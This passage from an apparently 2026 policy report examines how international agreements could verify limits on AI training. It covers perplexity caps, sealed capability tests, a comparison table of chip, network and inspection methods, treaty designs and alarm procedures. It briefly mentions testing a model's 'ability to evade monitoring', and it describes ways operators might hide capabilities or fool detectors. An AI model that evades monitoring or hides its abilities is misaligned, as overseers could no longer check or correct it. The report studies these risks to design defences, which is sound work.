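| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 are far more capable than GPT-4o but have almost the same log-perplexity. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores below o1 and o3. Kaplan also objects that developers can shift log-perplexity through their choice of training set-up or test format, and that limiting it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

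Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. The study covered 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If this held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into reinforcement learning.

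OpenAI's history suggests the effect could be weaker still. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the models became much more capable. A limit set at a perplexity just below GPT-4's would have prevented very little of that progress.

### What a sealed test could confirm

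An outsider can estimate training compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, but measuring perplexity requires running the model. Someone has to load the weights, feed in the test text and record the probability the model assigns to each token. Between rivals, this would have to happen in a sealed evaluation facility. The test takes little compute. Running ten million tokens through a model with 100 billion weights takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which a server with eight chips could do in about ten minutes.

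Under a perplexity limit, the operator wants its model to look worse than it is. The verifier would choose the test text only after receiving a hash of the weights, so that the operator couldn't predict the text and train the model to do badly on it. In ordinary testing, the risk is instead that a model does well by memorising the answers. OpenAI avoids this by testing its models on internal code that it knows isn't on the internet, as staff explain in a conversation quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of online notes.

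The parties would also need to measure perplexity over the same unit of text. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, for a perplexity of 16. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. It predicts the whole word equally well, but its perplexity is 4. Averaging the loss over characters instead of tokens removes this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily provide a shared test text.

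With these rules, a sealed test could confirm that a particular file had a particular perplexity on a particular text. It would be much harder to confirm that the model was no more capable than its perplexity indicated. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z because it assigns zero probability to every token containing one. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this, but might miss a subtler version. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model to bring out abilities that the developer has hidden.

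Tests of other abilities have the same weakness. Solving a problem shows that a model has the ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks it, because the model may only need a better prompt or a little more training. Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. According to oaoage, Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first two could be tested in a sealed facility, with the same uncertainty. The third depends on how a company uses its models, so inspectors would have to study the company.

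The operator also chooses which files to submit for testing. It could submit an early checkpoint and keep the finished model elsewhere, or leave out a second model. To link the tested file to the model that customers use, the verifier needs the training transcript. To rule out untested models, it needs to know what all the operator's chips were doing, so a limit on perplexity still requires the same accounting of chip use as a compute cap.

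## Combining the methods in one agreement

None of the methods described so far can verify a training limit on its own. Inspectors can count chips but can't see what the chips have computed, and a perfect rerun of a declared training run gives no information about an undeclared one. An agreement would have to combine methods, so negotiators need to know what each one adds, whom they would have to trust to use it, and whether it works yet.

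### What each method can show

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that require R&D are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The last column of the table starts from these ratings and corrects them using later tests. "Partly" means a method gives a rough answer or needs help from another method.

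| Method | Number of chips | Total compute | Kind of work | Which run | Data | Capability | Whom one must trust | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | The inspectors | Deployable |
| Audit of compute records | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | The operator, which writes the log | Deployable with willing companies, untested against a state |
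| Meters in chips | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | The chip maker | Requires R&D |
| Snapshots of chip memory | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | The chip maker | Requires R&D |
| Attested programs | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | The chip maker | Near-term for small jobs, R&D for large runs |
| Power sensors | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Whoever supplies the sensor | Near-term, tested on single chips |
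| Bandwidth limits | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | Whoever supplies the limiter | Near-term, prototype exists |
| Network taps | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Nobody, apart from simple optical parts | Parts exist, whole system unbuilt |
| Recomputation in a sealed facility | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | One's own machine in the facility | Requires R&D |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Nobody, if the cryptography holds | Requires R&D |
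| Chip register and location checks | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Chip makers and the governments that report | Near-term |
| Satellites and electricity data | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Electricity companies, for their data | Deployable for large sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | The people who talk | Deployable, effectiveness unknown |
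| Sealed capability test | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | One's own machine in the facility | Small pilots, R&D between rivals |

The evidence on power sensors has changed most since April. Researchers have now made the first published measurements of how often a power-based detector raises false alarms, and run the first systematic tests of classifiers against disguised training. The results support rating power sensors as near-term, but some disguises got past a detector more than half the time, and nobody has tried the sensors on a whole data centre.

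Work on bandwidth limits has also advanced since the April survey, which found no quantitative analysis of which limit would stop large training runs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin have now tested one limit on four chips. Network taps that hash traffic are not among the 20 mechanisms. The gateway by Cankaya and colleagues exists as a design and a software simulation, so it falls somewhere between "requires R&D" and "near-term". Exact recomputation has improved too, but it stays in the "requires R&D" group until someone reproduces a whole training run.

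The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals needs most are still the least mature, which was the survey's main finding. The table also shows that no method both counts all the chips and identifies the runs. Better engineering won't change that, so any agreement needs at least one method for counting chips and another for identifying runs.

### When layers add up

Suppose three checks each catch 60% of violations. If they fail independently, a violation escapes all three with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so together they catch about 94%. If every violation that escapes one check also escapes the other two, the second and third checks add nothing and the total stays at 60%. Even if the checks are otherwise independent, a 36% chance that the operator has found a trick that blinds all three at once lowers the total from 94% to 60%.

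Baker and colleagues build their whole plan from layers. They list six:

1. security features built into the AI chips
2. network taps outside the chips
3. analog sensors outside the chips, such as power meters
4. whistleblower programs
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence activities

They describe the layers as largely independent and argue that each could verify compliance on its own if fully built. Six independent layers that each caught 60% of violations would together catch 99.6%.

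The layers probably overlap more than that. Taps and sensors both need a secure place to analyse what they record, so one flaw in a shared sealed facility could disable both. Whistleblowers, interviews and much intelligence work depend on somebody who knows about the violation and reveals it, so a small and loyal team could defeat all three. Counting each group once leaves three checks (chips, outside devices and people), and the combined detection rate falls back to 94%. It would be lower still in late 2026. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around the chip features and outside devices until research progresses substantially, which leaves mainly the human sources. The 60% rate for each layer is also only an illustration, since nobody has measured a detection rate for any complete layer.

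Layers can also strengthen one another, because each technical barrier adds to the number of people who would have to keep the evasion secret. To defeat a chip's security, for example, an operator would probably need hardware security researchers. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students. A verifier could identify most of these people and offer them a safe way to report.

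Adding layers in the wrong place doesn't help. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks:

- confirming that declared work happened as declared
- confirming that it meets the rules
- accounting for everything else that declared chips did
- ruling out undeclared sites

An operator that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so the weakest verification task roughly sets the detection rate of the whole agreement. If checks at declared sites catch 94% of violations and the search for hidden sites catches 40%, the agreement catches about 40%. Spending more on recomputation would not raise that rate, but a better chip register would.

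An operator could also do half of a forbidden run on hidden chips and half in the unexplained time of declared ones. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin for this, such as halving the threshold for each verification task. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the search for hidden sites would then have to cover groups of chips that could do 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The 1,000 hidden chips in the running example would reach that total in 145 days.

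### Four designs for a whole system

Most proposals draw on the same methods. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of chip locations, six include satellites and six include challenge inspections. Only four include monitoring devices outside the chips, and three include rerunning declared work. Four designs combine these methods in very different ways.

The broadest study, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford, sorts possible agreements by whether states could verify them today or after five years of serious effort. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project, because they would run it together. The study rates rules on what data centres compute as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, it rates states' ability to verify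 them as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years.

For data centres, Harack and colleagues propose that the operator's chips or network equipment produce commitments to all the data and code involved. A neutral data centre, which the parties build and guard together, then receives the real data and tests whether it complies. The commitments could come from the confidential-computing features of existing chips or from new network hardware. Harack and colleagues suggest running both in parallel, so that anyone falsifying a record would have to defeat two systems that rest on different sources of trust.

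The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI relies much less on new technology. A coalition led by the United States and China would gather AI chips into monitored sites, where inspectors would have continuing physical access. Cameras, sensors, chip features and reruns would help as they become available. If the parties can't be sure enough what some chips are doing, the operator would switch those chips off and the verifier would monitor them to make sure they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient for chips in monitored sites, because the chips can all be shut down if everything else fails. Of the eight proposals they assess, this is the only one that gathers the chips in this way.

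Cankaya instead starts with the equipment. Network taps retrofitted to existing data centres would record network traffic in and out, and a sealed facility in the same building would check random samples. Guards or cameras would monitor who enters and which devices they touch, and sensors would detect radio or sound signals that might carry data out. These sensors would send the verifier only an alarm.

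The US-Chinese paper by Shih and colleagues, published on 24 November 2026, is more a survey of options than a finished system. It describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Inspections and audits would presumably count as oversight, recomputation and cryptographic proofs as proof, and chip features and network taps as infrastructure. The paper also discusses how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust, a question that the other designs mostly leave until after the equipment exists.

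### Where the designs disagree

The sharpest disagreement is about whether rivals can share a machine. Harack and colleagues' proposal needs a neutral data centre that both sides trust with their secrets. Cankaya instead has each side bring its own computers, and treats a chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the side relying on it made it. They disagree less about simple devices. Harack and colleagues think rivals could jointly manufacture a single-purpose monitor with older chip-making processes, but they agree that nobody can fully check an advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya's approach therefore looks safer for the fast computers that rerun secret work, though it requires installing everything two or three times.

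The designs also differ in how much they rely on human sources. Baker and colleagues treat interviews and whistleblower programs as full layers of verification, while Harack and colleagues consider them too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone. Harack and colleagues' view seems the better basis for a treaty, since nobody knows how many employees would report their own government.

The estimates of how long these methods would take to put in place are closer together than they look. Harack and colleagues say that several months of focused work might be enough to design, build and deploy monitors outside the chips, and Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months. Both figures depend on a serious effort that hasn't started. Verifying data-centre rules at scale also requires the neutral facility, inspections and extensive testing, so Harack and colleagues estimate a few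 years overall. New chip features would take longest, up to about eight years by Petrie and Aarne's estimate. Shih and colleagues give no date.

The plan by Scher and colleagues can start soonest because it allows the most intrusion. An operator would have to move its chips, host foreign inspectors and sometimes hand over copies of its models. In Cankaya's system, confidential data never leaves the operator's building, even in encrypted form, whereas the Oxford design sends it to the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty may have to cover military computing, and propose research into data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the military moved them to a secret location. Secret locations would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that keeps all chips at known sites.

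Negotiators can also reduce intrusion by choosing a rule that is easier to verify. Baker and colleagues point out that if the rule caps how much computing power each country owns, a verifier only needs to look for undeclared chips and can ignore what the declared ones do. The 1963 test-ban treaty similarly avoided a harder verification problem by not covering underground tests. In both cases, the parties can continue the activity that the agreement leaves out.

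How intrusive verification must be depends on how capable a cheater the agreement has to stop. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst on several points, including that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss. Cankaya's worst case is a government that colludes with all its companies. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear policy analyst Panda (2026) instead concludes from arms control that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning.

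Engineers should design a tap as if a hostile state will attack it, but governments that demand protection against every imaginable attack before they sign will probably never sign. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* offers a way to set priorities. A state with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but it could hardly do this to thousands of chips. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing would affect every chip in a production run, so more of the effort to guard against worst-case attacks should go to supply chains than to individual chips.

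### When an alarm goes off

Any of these systems will sometimes raise an alarm when the operator is honest. Kimpson compares an alarm from a power sensor to an "anomaly" in nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to investigate but isn't a finding of guilt. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declaration.

Cankaya warns that if the parties get used to dismissing alarms as malfunctions, a cheater can rely on the same excuse and the system stops deterring anyone. Cankaya also warns that treating every software bug as a violation will soon destroy the agreement through false accusations, and cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a reason not to escalate over ambiguous technical evidence. The parties therefore need to test the system thoroughly before relying on it, so that they know which faults are normal and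 how often they occur.

Some excuses for a failed rerun are easy to assess, such as a random memory error. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of how often these errors occur. One found at most about one per billion hours of a device's operation, and the other at most about thirty. In the earlier example, where a verifier reruns 300 of a training run's 10,000 segments, the original work and the rerun together take about 420,000 chip-hours. Even at the higher rate, the chance of any such error in that time is only about 1%. The studies date from 2011 and 2015 and cover only one kind of fault, so the parties would have to measure the rate on current chips. But an operator that blames memory errors in repeated audits is probably lying.

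If a second rerun matches the operator's record, the fault was in the first rerun. If it fails in the same way, the record is wrong, and the verifier has to find out why. A single bad segment between good ones might come from a faulty chip or from a cut in the transcript, though a cut usually leaves a much larger jump in the weights. Repair logs and the chip's error counts would provide further evidence.

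For cases that remain unclear, Baker and colleagues list responses in order of increasing cost. Applied to a group of servers whose traffic doesn't match its declared work, they might look like this:

1. The verifier asks for an explanation, such as a repair record or a late declaration.
2. It investigates that group, for instance by challenging many more of its traffic records.
3. It demands a more intrusive check on the group alone, such as an inspection of its chips.
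4. It demands that the operator pause the group.
5. The other parties impose partial penalties.

Cankaya adds that the procedure must reliably end with a decision between error and malice. It also needs deadlines, because a cluster of 10,000 chips can reach the cap of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. If the first three steps take a month, a forbidden run could finish before anyone orders a pause. Larger clusters would need shorter deadlines, or an automatic pause while the investigation continues.

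An operator might also cause harmless alarms on purpose, so that inspectors stop taking them seriously. The parties can guard against this by agreeing on how many to expect. If testing shows an average of two unexplained faults a month at a site, and the faults are independent, eight or more in one month would happen by chance about once in 900 months. The verifier could then investigate a count that high even if each fault had a plausible excuse. Because a bad software update can also cause many faults at once, a high count would justify an investigation but not a penalty.

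Inspectors also need to check whether a lack of alarms means that no violations occurred. Cankaya points out that a state can secretly practise attacks on a copy of the monitoring system and use only the ones that work reliably. Inspectors should therefore keep testing the system with known violations.

After establishing a violation, the verifier still has to decide who is responsible. The customer who rented the chips may have deceived the cloud company, or the company may have acted with its government's help. Baker and colleagues propose making cloud companies and governments report violations, since they should notice them before a foreign inspector does. A government that reports a company suggests by doing so that the company acted alone, while silence about a large violation on its territory suggests that the government was involved. This is a reasonable starting presumption, but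 a government could miss a well-hidden run, or report a company only after learning that inspectors were about to find the violation.

### From a shutdown to permitted work

If governments wanted to stop training within weeks, they would have to switch chips off and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm it, as David (in Somerville) expects. A shutdown is a blunt measure, but it is much easier to verify than a compute cap, because a power meter can show clearly that a site is off but can't measure how much computing a busy site has done. At the example site, 1,000 chips running in secret would draw about 1.4 megawatts, which would go unnoticed in a normal load of 140 megawatts but would stand out against a load near zero. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Barnett and colleagues, who think satellite images and electricity data could confirm that a chip factory has shut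 down. The same should be true of a large data centre.

Some supervision of working sites could begin almost as quickly. AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff of AI companies and data centres, question them about their projects and examine the hardware. It argues that inspectors who also had access to company records could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible for a large run that many employees know about, but less convincing for one that uses 0.8% of a site's annual computing and involves a handful of people under government orders.

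Other checks would take about a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to verify where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. The US Commerce Department, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these checks. Avellar and Grunewald note that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. The audited compute reports that Lifland proposes could develop alongside these methods.

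The technical tools matter most for turning chips back on. The MIRI draft's rule that chips stay off where checks fall short suggests a way to do this gradually. Suppose the example site turns on 20,000 of its 100,000 chips to serve customers, behind bandwidth limiters and network taps, and keeps the other 80,000 off. If the verifier can account for 95% of what the running chips do, the unexplained 5% is equivalent to 1,000 chips, which would take 289 days to reach the cap. With the whole site running, an unexplained 5% would reach it in 58 days.

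Permitted training would come last, because Lui considers it more demanding to verify than inference alone. Each group of chips that returns to work also makes it harder to account for enough of the total work. With all 100,000 chips running, the verifier would have to account for 99% of their work, instead of 95%, to keep the unexplained part at 1,000 chips' worth.
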